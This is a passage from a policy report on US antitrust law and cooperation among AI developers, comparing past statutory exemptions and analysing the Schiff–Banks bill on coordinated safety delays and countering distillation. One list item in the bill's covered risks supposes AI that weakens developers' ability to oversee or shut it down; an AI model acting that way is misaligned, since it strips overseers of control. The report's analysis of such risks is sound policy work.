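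This uncertainty seems to have discouraged cooperation. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but he would "absolutely" update them to deal with distillation. A new definition would only partly solve the problem, because a list of suspicious accounts can look like a customer list, and a joint decision to close those accounts can look like a boycott. Developers would face less antitrust risk if they shared technical signs of distillation and each decided for itself whom to block.

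The Act doesn't cover a developer's finding that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the danger is to people and no computer system is under attack. Congress mentioned weapons of mass destruction only in the list of purposes for which the government may use an indicator it has already received. The developer could still warn its competitors without the Act's exemption, at fairly low antitrust risk if it left out its commercial plans.

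A coordinated delay falls outside the Act even when the danger is a cyberattack. Suppose three developers have models that can break into hospital networks, and they agree to wait 90 days before releasing them while hospitals repair their software. The antitrust exemption protects companies that exchange or provide a "defensive measure", but these developers would be promising each other not to sell. They could argue that the delay is "assistance" to the hospitals, but a judge who agreed would be reading a very large exception into that one word, and would still have to explain why a joint release schedule was not future competitive planning.

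Under the Act, the three developers could share the flaws and repairs with each other and with the hospitals, but each would have to decide alone how long to hold back its model. The Schiff–Banks bill borrows the Act's approach to sharing and assistance, but its sponsors added separate protection for delays because the 2015 Act has none.

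## What do other statutory exemptions show?

The cybersecurity law is one of many exemptions that Congress has written for cooperation between rivals. The five in the table protect companies in different ways. The 1990 law on television violence is the closest to a coordinated delay, because Congress wanted competitors to agree to hold something back for the public good.

| Law | Conduct covered | Gatekeeper | Main exclusions | Expiry | Use and outcome |
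|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb-Pomerene Act (1918) | Associations that only export goods | None, but associations register with the FTC | Harm to competition inside the United States | None | Limited use, and several associations left in 2004 |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, extended in 1993 and 2004) | Joint research and production, and the work of standards organizations | None, but ventures must notify the government to limit damages | Most limits on what members sell or research separately | None | Hundreds of notifications, with an effect that is hard to measure |
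| Television Program Improvement Act (1990) | Voluntary guidelines on televised violence | None | Boycotts | December 1993 | Joint standards and warnings, but Congress legislated anyway |
| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) | Repairing date failures in computers and sharing information about them | None | Boycotts, dividing markets, fixing prices or output | July 2001 | Few serious failures, after a huge repair effort |
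| Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (2006) | Developing, making and distributing medical countermeasures | The health secretary and the attorney general | Price-fixing, and limits on production without express approval | 31 March 2025, under a December 2024 amendment | Unclear |

### Television violence

In the 1980s, Senator Paul Simon of Illinois saw someone "being sawed in half by a chain saw" on television. He asked the industry to reduce the violence, and its representatives replied that antitrust law kept them from agreeing on standards. Schlegel (1993), in *The Television Violence Act of 1990*, also notes that violence attracted viewers, so a network that cut back alone would lose some of its audience to the others. AI developers give much the same reason for not slowing down alone.

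The House passed an exemption by 399 votes to 18 in August 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FIRST OFF* (1989), and the final version became law on 1 December 1990. It let broadcasters, cable companies and producers develop and distribute voluntary guidelines on violence without anyone's approval. The text in FindLaw's *Television program improvement* (2024) shows that the exemption excluded any agreement that resulted in a boycott and applied only to what companies did in the next three years. Congress did not require the networks to meet, and gave no official the power to enforce what they agreed.

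The networks did not use the exemption for two years. ABC, CBS and NBC announced joint standards against "gratuitous" and "excessive" violence in December 1992, under pressure from Simon. The standards did not define violence, and each network interpreted them for itself. In June 1993 the three networks and Fox promised to show warnings before violent programs. They hoped to avoid a rating system like the one for movies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Networks Agree to TV Violence Warnings* (1993).

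Simon had presented the exemption as a way to let the industry act voluntarily. But in August 1993 he gave the industry 60 days to start reducing violence or face action by Congress. By January 1994 the networks had agreed to outside monitoring, and an aide said that Simon would oppose further legislation once the monitoring was in place (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Networks endorse 'violence monitor,' apparently dodging federal regulation* (1994)). The exemption seems to have worked mainly by removing the industry's excuse for not acting, and the networks then acted when Simon threatened them with congressional action.

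It is hard to tell whether television became less violent. The networks paid for a study by the University of California, Los Angeles, whose researchers watched nearly 3,000 hours of programs from the 1994–95 season. According to The Spokesman-Review's *TV Violence Not So Bad, Study Shows*, they found the networks generally responsible but still saw too much violence in movies, children's programs and promotions. The networks also often failed to show the warnings they had promised. A study funded by the cable industry found in 1998 that six out of ten shows contained violence, whereas research funded by the broadcast networks had reported a steady decline (Walsh (1998), in *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children’s TV Shows*). Both projects began after the exemption had expired, so neither could compare television before and after it.

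Congress acted without waiting for better evidence. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the networks' efforts had not dissuaded Congress from pursuing a chip that would let parents block programs. The next year, Congress required the chip in new television sets. Cooperating therefore did not allow broadcasters to avoid regulation.

### After the television exemption expired

In November 1993, two weeks before the exemption ended, the Association of Independent Television Stations (1993) asked the Justice Department whether it could continue its own program. It had distributed guidelines and suggested warnings that June. All its members and 53 other stations had adopted them or had similar policies, but the association worried that losing the exemption might hinder its work.

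The U.S. Department of Justice replied in January that it had no present intention of challenging the program. Its *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994) compared the guidelines to ordinary industry standards. The department thought they might even help competition, because parents who knew what was in a show might let their children watch more television. The conduct that Congress had exempted was therefore probably lawful even without the exemption, at least for the independent stations.

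The department already favored the guidelines' goal, however. Attorney General Janet Reno had publicly told the entertainment industry in October to reduce violence or face federal action, according to Education Week's *Chronology of Television Violence* (1993). The department's answer also depended on three facts: stations could ignore the guidelines without losing their membership, each chose its own programs, and nobody planned a boycott. AI developers could cite the letter if they published joint advice on testing and left every release decision to the individual company. The letter would do little to support the 90-day agreement, which doesn't leave that decision to each company.

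The weakness of voluntary guidelines led to a second proposal. In 1999 the Senate voted 98–0 to let entertainment companies enforce their codes as well as write them. Senator Orrin Hatch said that companies feared antitrust liability if they jointly cut off a video rental chain that ignored age limits. The proposal never became law.

The chairman of the FTC, Robert Pitofsky, thought the industry did not need an exemption. In the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Violence in the Media* (2001), he testified that a trade group could usually publish the names of companies that broke its code, withdraw its seal of approval or expel them. These penalties would become an antitrust problem if a company could not compete without the seal or membership. Industry-wide boycotts would also raise concerns. He warned that it is "very hard" to write an exemption that covers only the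 intended conduct, though he did not think a carefully drafted one would do harm.

Pitofsky was reassuring about a rating system because he saw little threat to prices, output or innovation. But a coordinated delay directly reduces output for a while, and may slow innovation too. The milder penalties he described could still help AI developers enforce a testing standard, as long as a company that failed to meet it could keep selling.

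### What a limit on damages changes

Congress took a more cautious approach to joint research in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees that a court will judge a joint venture under the rule of reason, and it replaces treble damages with actual damages if the venture has notified the Justice Department and the FTC. Both protections extend to similar state antitrust laws. The Act does not make any agreement lawful, and the agencies publish a notice of the venture but do not approve it.

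In a finding reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard*, Congress said that companies might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation. Many companies have filed notifications, which cost little. But courts were already fairly tolerant of joint research, so it is hard to say how many ventures exist because of the Act.

To see what the limit on damages is worth, suppose it covered a three-month delay by three AI developers:

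1. Ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, for a total of $600 million over the three months.
2. A jury finds that the delay made the service worth 10 percent less, so the subscribers have lost $60 million.
3. In an ordinary antitrust case, the court trebles the loss and awards $180 million.
4. Under the limit, the award stays at $60 million, plus interest and the plaintiffs' legal costs.

The difference is even larger for a developer that refuses to settle. Each defendant in an antitrust conspiracy is normally liable for the whole award, and courts subtract earlier settlements after trebling. If one of the three settled for $20 million, the other two would face $160 million in an ordinary case but only $40 million under the limit. A developer with a good defense would be under much less pressure to settle. Plaintiffs' lawyers would also have less reason to bring a weak case.

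Even with damages limited, subscribers could still demand internal documents, litigate for years and obtain an injunction that ended the delay. A frontier developer can afford to pay $60 million, so these may be the more serious threats. Guaranteeing rule-of-reason treatment would reduce the criminal risk, since the Justice Department generally reserves criminal cases under Section 1 for per se violations.

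The Act would not cover the delay. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products, and most agreements that restrict their separate research. The three developers could use it for a joint laboratory that designed tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons, but not for their promise to hold back a model that failed those tests.

Even if Congress removed these exclusions, the developers would still have trouble defending the delay. The current text of the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard* (2024) has courts consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", which leaves the problem from *Professional Engineers* unsolved. A law that guaranteed only the rule of reason could therefore give the developers a better test without letting the court consider their main argument.

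### A deadline everyone could see

By 1998, companies were rushing to repair computers that might misread the year 2000 as 1900. In July, the Justice Department told a securities industry group that sharing information about the problem did not violate antitrust law. According to FindLaw, some people still thought legislation was needed to calm businesses' fears, and Congress passed an exemption in October.

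The U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) let companies make agreements "solely for the purpose of" preventing or repairing date failures, or sharing information about them. The word "solely" makes this stricter than the 2015 cybersecurity law, which allows companies to have other motives. If an AI exemption used this wording, a plaintiff might defeat it by showing that the developers also wanted relief from an expensive race. Congress also excluded agreements to "fix prices or output", and the same exclusion in an AI exemption would probably rule out a coordinated delay.

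The 1998 law also addressed the fear of being sued over inaccurate information, which AI developers might share. In private lawsuits, a company was generally not liable for a false statement about its readiness unless it knew the statement was false, intended to mislead or was reckless. An engineer could therefore pass on an honest but mistaken warning with less fear of a lawsuit, a protection that the antitrust exemption alone would not have given.

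Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, but companies and governments had spent vast sums on repairs, so it is impossible to tell how much the exemption contributed. Congress could choose a sensible expiry date for it, 14 July 2001, because everyone knew when the danger would arrive, which is not true of the danger from AI.

### Approval for medical countermeasures

The pandemic preparedness law of 2006 puts officials in charge of coordination. Under the U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination*, the health secretary can meet with companies developing vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures, and the companies do not violate antitrust law by taking part. The secretary notifies the attorney general and the FTC before each meeting and keeps a verbatim transcript.

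Any agreement that comes out of the meetings needs separate approval. The secretary sends it to the attorney general with an explanation of why the companies have to cooperate. The attorney general consults the FTC's chairman and has 15 business days to decide, which can be extended by 10 more. Approval lasts for three years, and the attorney general must then renew it unless there is reason not to. These deadlines make the process look much faster than the one under section 708, and the president does not have to find a threat to national defense.

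The attorney general can approve restrictions on production, but the law never protects an agreement on the price of a countermeasure. Any substantial harm to competition must be reasonably necessary for "ensuring the availability" of the product. This condition suits companies that divide up the manufacture of a vaccine, but it would exclude developers who wanted to make an AI model unavailable for 90 days. Congress could use the same procedure for AI but would have to change this condition.

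The government does not seem to have made the exemption its usual tool, and it is unclear whether companies have received any approvals under it. During COVID-19, FEMA instead used section 708 for its agreement on medical supplies. Congress originally gave the exemption six years and then extended it several times, sometimes for only a few months, so a company planning a long project could not have been sure that the protection would last.

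### Protection at home but not abroad

The Webb-Pomerene Act shows that when an exemption has no expiry date, an agency can broaden it considerably without a new law. Congress passed the act in 1918 so that American exporters could join together against foreign cartels. At first, an association had to sell its members' goods abroad to qualify. *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (1993) explains that in 1924 the FTC decided members could qualify merely by dividing up export orders and fixing prices.

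Exporters still found the Webb-Pomerene Act risky to use, because their protection depended on not harming competition at home. GAO's *Clarifying Webb-Pomerene Act Needed to Help Increase U.S. Exports* reported that many officials and executives thought the Act had not achieved its potential. Uncertainty about antitrust, which the Act was supposed to remove, was a major reason. In 2004 two fertilizer associations dissolved and three film associations gave up their registrations, according to the FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings*.

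The Act also did not protect exporters from foreign governments. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, an American export association argued that European competition law should not apply to conduct that American law allowed. The European Court of Justice rejected the argument because the Webb-Pomerene Act permitted export cartels but did not require them. A voluntary agreement under section 708 would face the same objection.

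### When should Congress grant an exemption?

In 2007 a bipartisan commission that Congress had created to review the antitrust laws counted 30 statutory immunities and doubted the value of most of them. The Antitrust Modernization Commission's *AMC Final Report* advises Congress to consider three things before granting an exemption or keeping one:

- whether the conduct could actually expose companies to antitrust liability;
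- how much the exemption would probably harm consumers;
- whether a particular social goal outweighs the benefits that consumers get from competition.

The Commission wanted the companies to provide evidence that their goal matters more than competition and that the exemption is the least restrictive way to achieve it. It said Congress should build a public record and consult the Justice Department and the FTC. If Congress grants the exemption, the Commission said, it should protect as little conduct as possible, consider limiting damages instead of abolishing liability, and set an expiry date. The FTC should report on the effects before Congress votes on renewal.

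The Commission disfavored exemptions partly because Congress hears mostly from the companies that want them. A few companies gain a lot from an exemption and lobby for it, while millions of customers each lose a little and seldom object. The Commission also argued that protected companies have less reason to become efficient or improve their products. As evidence of the harm, it cited a study of states that still regulated trucking, where antitrust immunity raised rates for smaller shipments by about 12 percent.

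The Commission did not consider legal certainty a good enough reason for an exemption, because every business has to manage the risk of lawsuits. Jonathan Jacobson, one of its twelve members, argued that if freedom from litigation were a valid reason, "there would be immunities from the antitrust laws everywhere" (PropertyCasualty360, *Insurer Antitrust Exemption Should Be Eliminated, Federal Commission Says*, 2007). According to ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran, Commission Urges* (2007), four members wanted Congress to repeal Webb-Pomerene and the exemptions for insurance, shipping and export trading companies.

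This objection is weaker for safety warnings than for insurance. A company that shares a warning takes the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public, so even a small risk may deter it from sharing. Congress seems to have accepted this reasoning in 1998 and 2015, when it protected information sharing that the Justice Department already considered lawful.

The 90-day agreement would do better on the Commission's first criterion because it clearly could expose the developers to liability. It would do worse on the second because customers would have to wait for a product they wanted. The developers would need to show that preventing a biological attack justified the delay and, as under section 708, that no less restrictive arrangement would be enough.

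## What would the Schiff–Banks bill allow?

The Schiff–Banks bill would let the three developers carry out their 90-day agreement without anyone's approval, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted almost entirely for security reasons. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House the same day.

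The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against foreign attacks. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, emphasized Chinese espionage, while *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, led with distillation. The bill's one paragraph on coordinated delay would change the law more than any other part.

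### The six covered risks

The exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies only to cooperation on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". This means the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

1. Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or of an organization that one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security. Theft and distillation count, and so does a model that one of these countries develops in secret.
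2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to harm security or public health.
4. Substantially weaken the ability of developers, auditors or officials to oversee the AI or shut it down.
5. Improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
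6. Be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk, or that benefits one of the four countries.

This list covers much more than the 2015 cybersecurity law does. But the bill would not protect developers who jointly delayed a model because it gave dangerous advice to depressed teenagers, helped scammers or threatened jobs. The sponsors set no minimum number of casualties or minimum probability, so developers could act on a danger they foresaw during training.

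The list also resolves most of the doubt about distillation. A private Chinese lab might deny that its government controls it, which would make the first risk hard to prove. The developers could then rely on the sixth risk, because the bill's definition of unauthorized access includes systematic querying to copy a model's abilities. They would only have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of, for example, a cyber weapon.

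### Sharing information and help

The bill first protects exchanges of information or assistance about a covered risk. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff. If a developer discovered a way to get advice on growing pathogens out of its model, it could tell its competitors how the method works and lend them engineers to help block it. The exemption is open to any private organization, including startups and nonprofit evaluators, and to state and local governments.

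The bill would require advance notice only for delays and other limits on AI, so companies would not have to notify anyone before sharing. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), suggests a broader requirement because it mentions advance notice of "any coordinated action".

A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. A large developer could send warnings to a small safety team, keep a record of who read them and bar that team from discussing them with sales staff. This would be harder for a startup in which the same five people handle safety, products and prices. The bill does not define "reasonable", so a court would decide whether the startup had done enough. A recipient that misused a warning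 would lose the exemption, but a sender that had acted in good faith would apparently keep it.

The sharing provision does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The sponsors took this list from the 2015 law but left out two items, customer lists and future competitive planning. Developers could therefore compare the accounts they suspected of distillation and warn each other about an unreleased model, including when it would go on sale if the date mattered to the risk. Warnings would become more useful, but competitors would learn valuable information about each other's plans.

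### Delay after notice

The bill also protects agreements to reduce covered risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" AI. The limit can apply to anything from training to release and has no maximum length. The provision could therefore cover Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, the milder 90-day agreement, or an agreement to sell a model only to trusted customers.

Before the limit takes effect, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the limit. They do not have to wait for a reply, so three developers could file in the morning and stop a release that afternoon. Under section 708, they would first need a presidential finding, meetings with officials and the attorney general's approval. The drawback is that nobody outside the companies has to consider whether the delay is necessary before it begins.

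Officials must keep the notice from the public and may use it only to seek an injunction under the bill. Apparently, they could not use it to build a criminal case or pass it to a state attorney general. Secrecy makes sense for a document that might explain how a model helps someone make a weapon, and it encourages companies to be frank. But the bill keeps the whole notice secret, including the length of the delay and the companies' names, if they give them, so a subscriber might never learn that there was an agreement to challenge.

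The secrecy clause also has a drafting problem. The companies would need the notice in court to prove they had filed it, yet its contents "shall be used solely" for the attorney general's injunction cases. A judge would probably read this as restricting officials and let the companies use their own copy, but a plaintiff could object.

The exemption has no expiry date, so developers would avoid the lapses that interrupted the cybersecurity law. But Congress would be writing permanent rules for a technology that changes every few months, without a deadline that might lead it to revise them. It would also lack evidence that might prompt changes, because no agency would have to report on how companies used the exemption.

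### Proving an exclusive purpose

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" that the bill protects. The word "exclusive" is slightly misleading, because the definition allows other purposes for an "insubstantial part" of the action.

This defense would let the developers avoid the rule in *Professional Engineers*. The court would ask why they delayed the model, and would not have to decide whether the delay was good for competition. The bill does not require the developers to prove that the danger was real or that a shorter delay would have been inadequate, so a delay based on a sincere mistake about the model could still qualify. An implausible danger or an excessive delay would matter mainly as evidence that the developers had another motive.

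The definition is easier to apply to information than to delay. If a ten-page warning contains nine pages about a weakness and one about prices, a judge can see which part served another purpose. A delay with two motives is harder to divide. A judge might ask whether the companies would have waited as long without the commercial benefit, but nothing in the text settles whether that is the right test.

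Companies would also have trouble ending a lawsuit early. Courts would judge a company's purpose from emails, meeting notes and testimony, so a plaintiff would have a good argument for obtaining this evidence before the judge ruled. Unlike the 2015 law, the bill does not require prompt dismissal. A company would be much more likely to win than under current law, but the case would not necessarily be shorter.

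### When the attorney general could still stop a delay

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction in two situations, if the conduct would otherwise violate antitrust law. In the first, the companies fail to prove good faith and an exclusive purpose. In the second, they meant well but their conduct is "reasonably likely" to increase covered risks overall. In the second situation, a court could end the delay, but the companies would keep their defense against damages.

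A well-meant delay could increase risk if, for example, the model was unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, because attackers with other tools might exploit those flaws while hospitals waited for the model. An attorney general could also argue that an American delay gives Chinese labs time to catch up, since AI developed by China can be a covered risk. This argument might appeal to the current administration, which has dismissed the companies' wider request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

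However, the attorney general could not stop a delay sincerely meant to reduce risk for costing customers too much. A 90-day wait that cost subscribers a billion dollars and made a biological attack very slightly less likely would still qualify, as long as total risk went down. The bill has no equivalent of section 708's search for a less anticompetitive arrangement.

### The missing limits on delay agreements

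The bill's list of forbidden conduct applies only to the sharing provision. For delay agreements, the bill relies on the exclusive-purpose test to exclude such conduct. The sponsors' summary says that price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization would remain illegal, without drawing this distinction.

The obvious reason for the difference is that a coordinated delay limits output, and an agreement to keep a model from certain customers looks like a boycott. Applying the whole list might therefore cancel much of the protection for delay. But the sponsors could have kept the ban on price-fixing without causing that problem. As the bill stands, developers might argue that a high minimum price "limits" the use of a dangerous model. They would probably lose, because higher prices also bring in more money, but under the sharing provision they could not make that argument at all.

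### State law and private suits

Customers could still sue over conduct outside the exemption and recover treble damages. They could also ask for an injunction, but only the attorney general could argue that a sincere delay increases risk. The exemption covers only antitrust claims, so a business customer whose model arrived late could sue for breach of contract, and the developer would have no defense like the one in section 708.

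The bill is less clear about state antitrust law. Its definition of antitrust laws, borrowed from the 2015 law, includes state laws only if they are consistent with federal law. The sponsors added that state laws "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict". This seems intended to exempt companies from stricter state laws too, because a company can usually obey a strict law and a lenient one at the same time. But a plaintiff could argue that a state law forbidding a delay that Congress exempted does conflict, and so falls outside the exemption.

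The companies could then argue that federal law overrides the conflicting state law, and they would probably win. The sponsors could have avoided the dispute by copying the 2015 law's express override of state law.

### The 90-day agreement under the bill

If Congress passed the bill, the three developers could proceed as follows:

1. They identify the risk. Helping someone make a biological weapon is on the list, but the help must be substantial. They should set the failing score accordingly and record their reasons.
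2. They send the notice before signing, since the agreement restricts future releases from the day it takes effect. It should describe the test, the failing score and the 90 days.
3. When a model fails, its developer holds it back. A cautious developer would send a second notice naming the model, in case a court thought the first one too general.
4. If the developer tells the other two about the failure, they keep the news away from staff who plan their own releases.
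5. If subscribers sue, the developers produce the notice and the evidence of their purpose. If they win on the defense, they owe no antitrust damages.
6. The attorney general can still ask a court to end the delay by showing that it increases risk overall.

The agreement fits the bill's terms well because it concerns a listed danger, applies only to models that fail the test, and has a fixed end. The developers would have better evidence of their purpose if an independent laboratory ran the test and each developer could release its model as soon as it had fixed the problem. Nobody can guarantee the result in advance, because the Antitrust Division does not have to answer the notice.

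The bill would do little for the defendants in *Buist*, because it does not expressly apply to past conduct and it requires companies to give notice before a joint slowdown begins.

### If the developers also profit

Almost any coordinated delay benefits the companies commercially, because it lets them spend less on competing. That benefit alone would not defeat the defense, since it may not be the purpose of the delay. Suppose each developer saves $50 million in computing costs while it waits. If its records show that it would have waited even without the saving, the saving should not matter.

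The records might instead show that safety staff asked for 30 days and the executives chose 90 so that they could renew customers' contracts before the new model arrived. Two-thirds of the delay would then have served a commercial purpose, which is a substantial share. The developers might lose protection for all 90 days, not only the extra 60, because the definition applies to the action as a whole.

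### If they exclude a smaller rival

The three developers could leave a startup out of the agreement without harming it much, because the startup could release its own model during the delay and win some of their customers. Their lawyers would worry more if the developers withheld safety warnings from the startup to damage it, because that would undermine the developers' claim to good faith.

The case is harder if two of the developers also rent out computing power. Suppose all three agree that nobody will supply the startup until its models pass their test. This is a boycott in ordinary antitrust terms, and the sharing provision would not protect it. But the delay provision covers agreements that limit "artificial intelligence", not only the companies' own AI, and the ban on boycotts does not apply to that provision. If the three could prove that they acted for safety, they might be allowed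 to shut down a competitor.

The startup would have no right under the bill to see the evidence, take a different test or appeal. A court might treat this unfairness as a sign of bad faith, much as the lack of a hearing counted against the stock exchange in *Silver*. Still, the lack of these rights is probably the bill's most serious gap, because established developers could sincerely believe their smaller rivals are the reckless ones.

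### If they extend the delay

On day 80, the developers decide they need another 60 days. Their notice described a 90-day restriction, so they should send a new notice before day 91. Nothing in the bill prevents them from doing this repeatedly.

If developers forgot the second notice, they could owe treble damages for the extra two months. With ten million subscribers paying $20 a month and a 10 percent loss of value, those damages would be $120 million, however good the developers' reasons were.

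A delay also becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. If the developer fixes the model on day 40, it needs another safety reason to keep waiting. If a foreign lab releases an equally dangerous model on day 100, holding back the American one may no longer reduce the risk much, and the attorney general would have a stronger case for an injunction.

### The supporters' case

The bill's backers include Google (a defendant in *Buist*), the Law Reform Institute, and several trade and advocacy groups, such as the Software Information Industry Association and Encode AI. The fullest argument for the bill comes from Just Security, whose writers developed their own proposal through the institute in 2025. The institute then advised the sponsors' offices.

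They argue mainly that current law slows urgent contact between competitors. A researcher who finds a dangerous weakness may need to call a competitor the same day, but in-house lawyers cannot easily approve the call. The Justice Department and the FTC can review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. The notification procedure for joint research generally doesn't suit informal contact between researchers. Small companies have even fewer options because they have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

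They also give a less familiar reason for coordinated delay. Anthropic initially limited the preview of its Mythos model to trusted partners who would use it for defense. OpenAI began the same way with GPT-5.6, at the government's request. A limited release makes distillation harder, but if several companies have comparable models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one of them. The companies would therefore have to restrict access together, and a court could treat that as a limit on output.

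The supporters also cite Meserole's testimony that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6, partly because of distillation. The UK AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking ability between closed models and those anyone can download, and found that it shrank less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Both findings suggest that the lead is short, but neither shows how much of the change a joint defense against distillation could have prevented.

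The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle is also limited. It comes largely from Meserole's testimony, the companies' public statements and private remarks by their employees. The writers acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation, and the bill would remove neither. They think the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That seems fair for technical warnings, which are easy to check against the stated purpose. It is less convincing for secret delays, because the safeguards depend on someone learning of the agreement and taking it to court.

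### From the defense bill to a separate bill

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill. Latta's version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 18 June. Schiff and Banks filed theirs on 13 July, and Congress printed it in its daily record. The separate bill followed ten days later with some important changes.

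| | Latta's amendment, 18 June | Schiff and Banks's amendment, 13 July | Separate bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The attorney general | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| What the delay provision protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | The same | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| How officials could remove protection | The attorney general or the FTC finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The attorney general makes the same finding | No power to do so by a finding alone |
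| Stricter state laws | No special rule | No special rule | Added rule on when state law is consistent |

The July changes mostly favored the companies. Under the earlier drafts, a plaintiff could have argued that Congress had protected companies' discussions about a delay but not the delay itself. An official could also have taken the exemption away by making a finding, so a company that had relied on it might have lost its defense because a new attorney general disagreed. The separate bill protects the agreement itself and requires the attorney general to persuade a judge to take the exemption away.

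Filing these amendments did not add them to the defense bill. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, Williams (2026) reported on 23 July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Senate Democrats voted on 14 July against opening debate, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. Gold described this as a past attempt, so the exemption seems to have been removed.

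The full Senate apparently had not passed its own defense bill by mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version. In December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed documents from the House stage but no final text agreed with the Senate. Negotiators could still add an AI exemption to the final text.

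The separate bill has made little visible progress. The House version, H.R. 9914, had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors in late July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). It went to the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee with Banks as its only cosponsor, according to WTFVote's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026). Neither version had become law by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

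## How should a safe harbor for AI safety agreements be designed?

Most choices in designing a safe harbor involve giving up some speed or some control. Schiff and Banks chose speed in their bill, which would let developers share warnings without telling any official and start a joint delay on the day they notify the Justice Department. However, companies that only want to avoid competing could file the same notice. A slower and narrower rule would stop more of them, but developers who discover a dangerous capability days before a release cannot wait months for permission.

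### The withdrawn guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaboration between competitors included two "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume that a collaboration was lawful. One was for companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. The other was for joint research, as long as at least three independent research efforts could take its place. ICLE, a law and economics research center, defends safe harbors for companies with small combined market shares because such companies generally lack the power to raise prices or restrict output for long. It notes that the agencies' safe harbor did not apply to agreements that were illegal per se.

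A limit on market share is a poor fit for AI safety agreements. A coordinated delay works only if it includes most of the companies that could release a dangerous model, so the participants in the most useful agreements would have a combined share well above 20 percent. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in startups, nevertheless asked for safe harbors that depend partly on market power. Under such a rule, startups could share warnings with each other at fairly low legal risk, but three frontier developers probably could not.

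The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Cadwalader, they said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. They also thought the guidelines did not address new technologies such as AI. They offered no replacement and told businesses to read the statutes and cases for themselves. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* pointed out that many companies lack the expertise to do this. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity stayed in force.

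Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal when he was a commissioner. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) announced that the deadline had moved from 24 April to 21 May and that new guidance would build on the old guidelines. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they had apparently published nothing by mid-November.

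New guidelines may include little about AI safety. In September, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). That month, a senior American official also said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

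### What should it cover?

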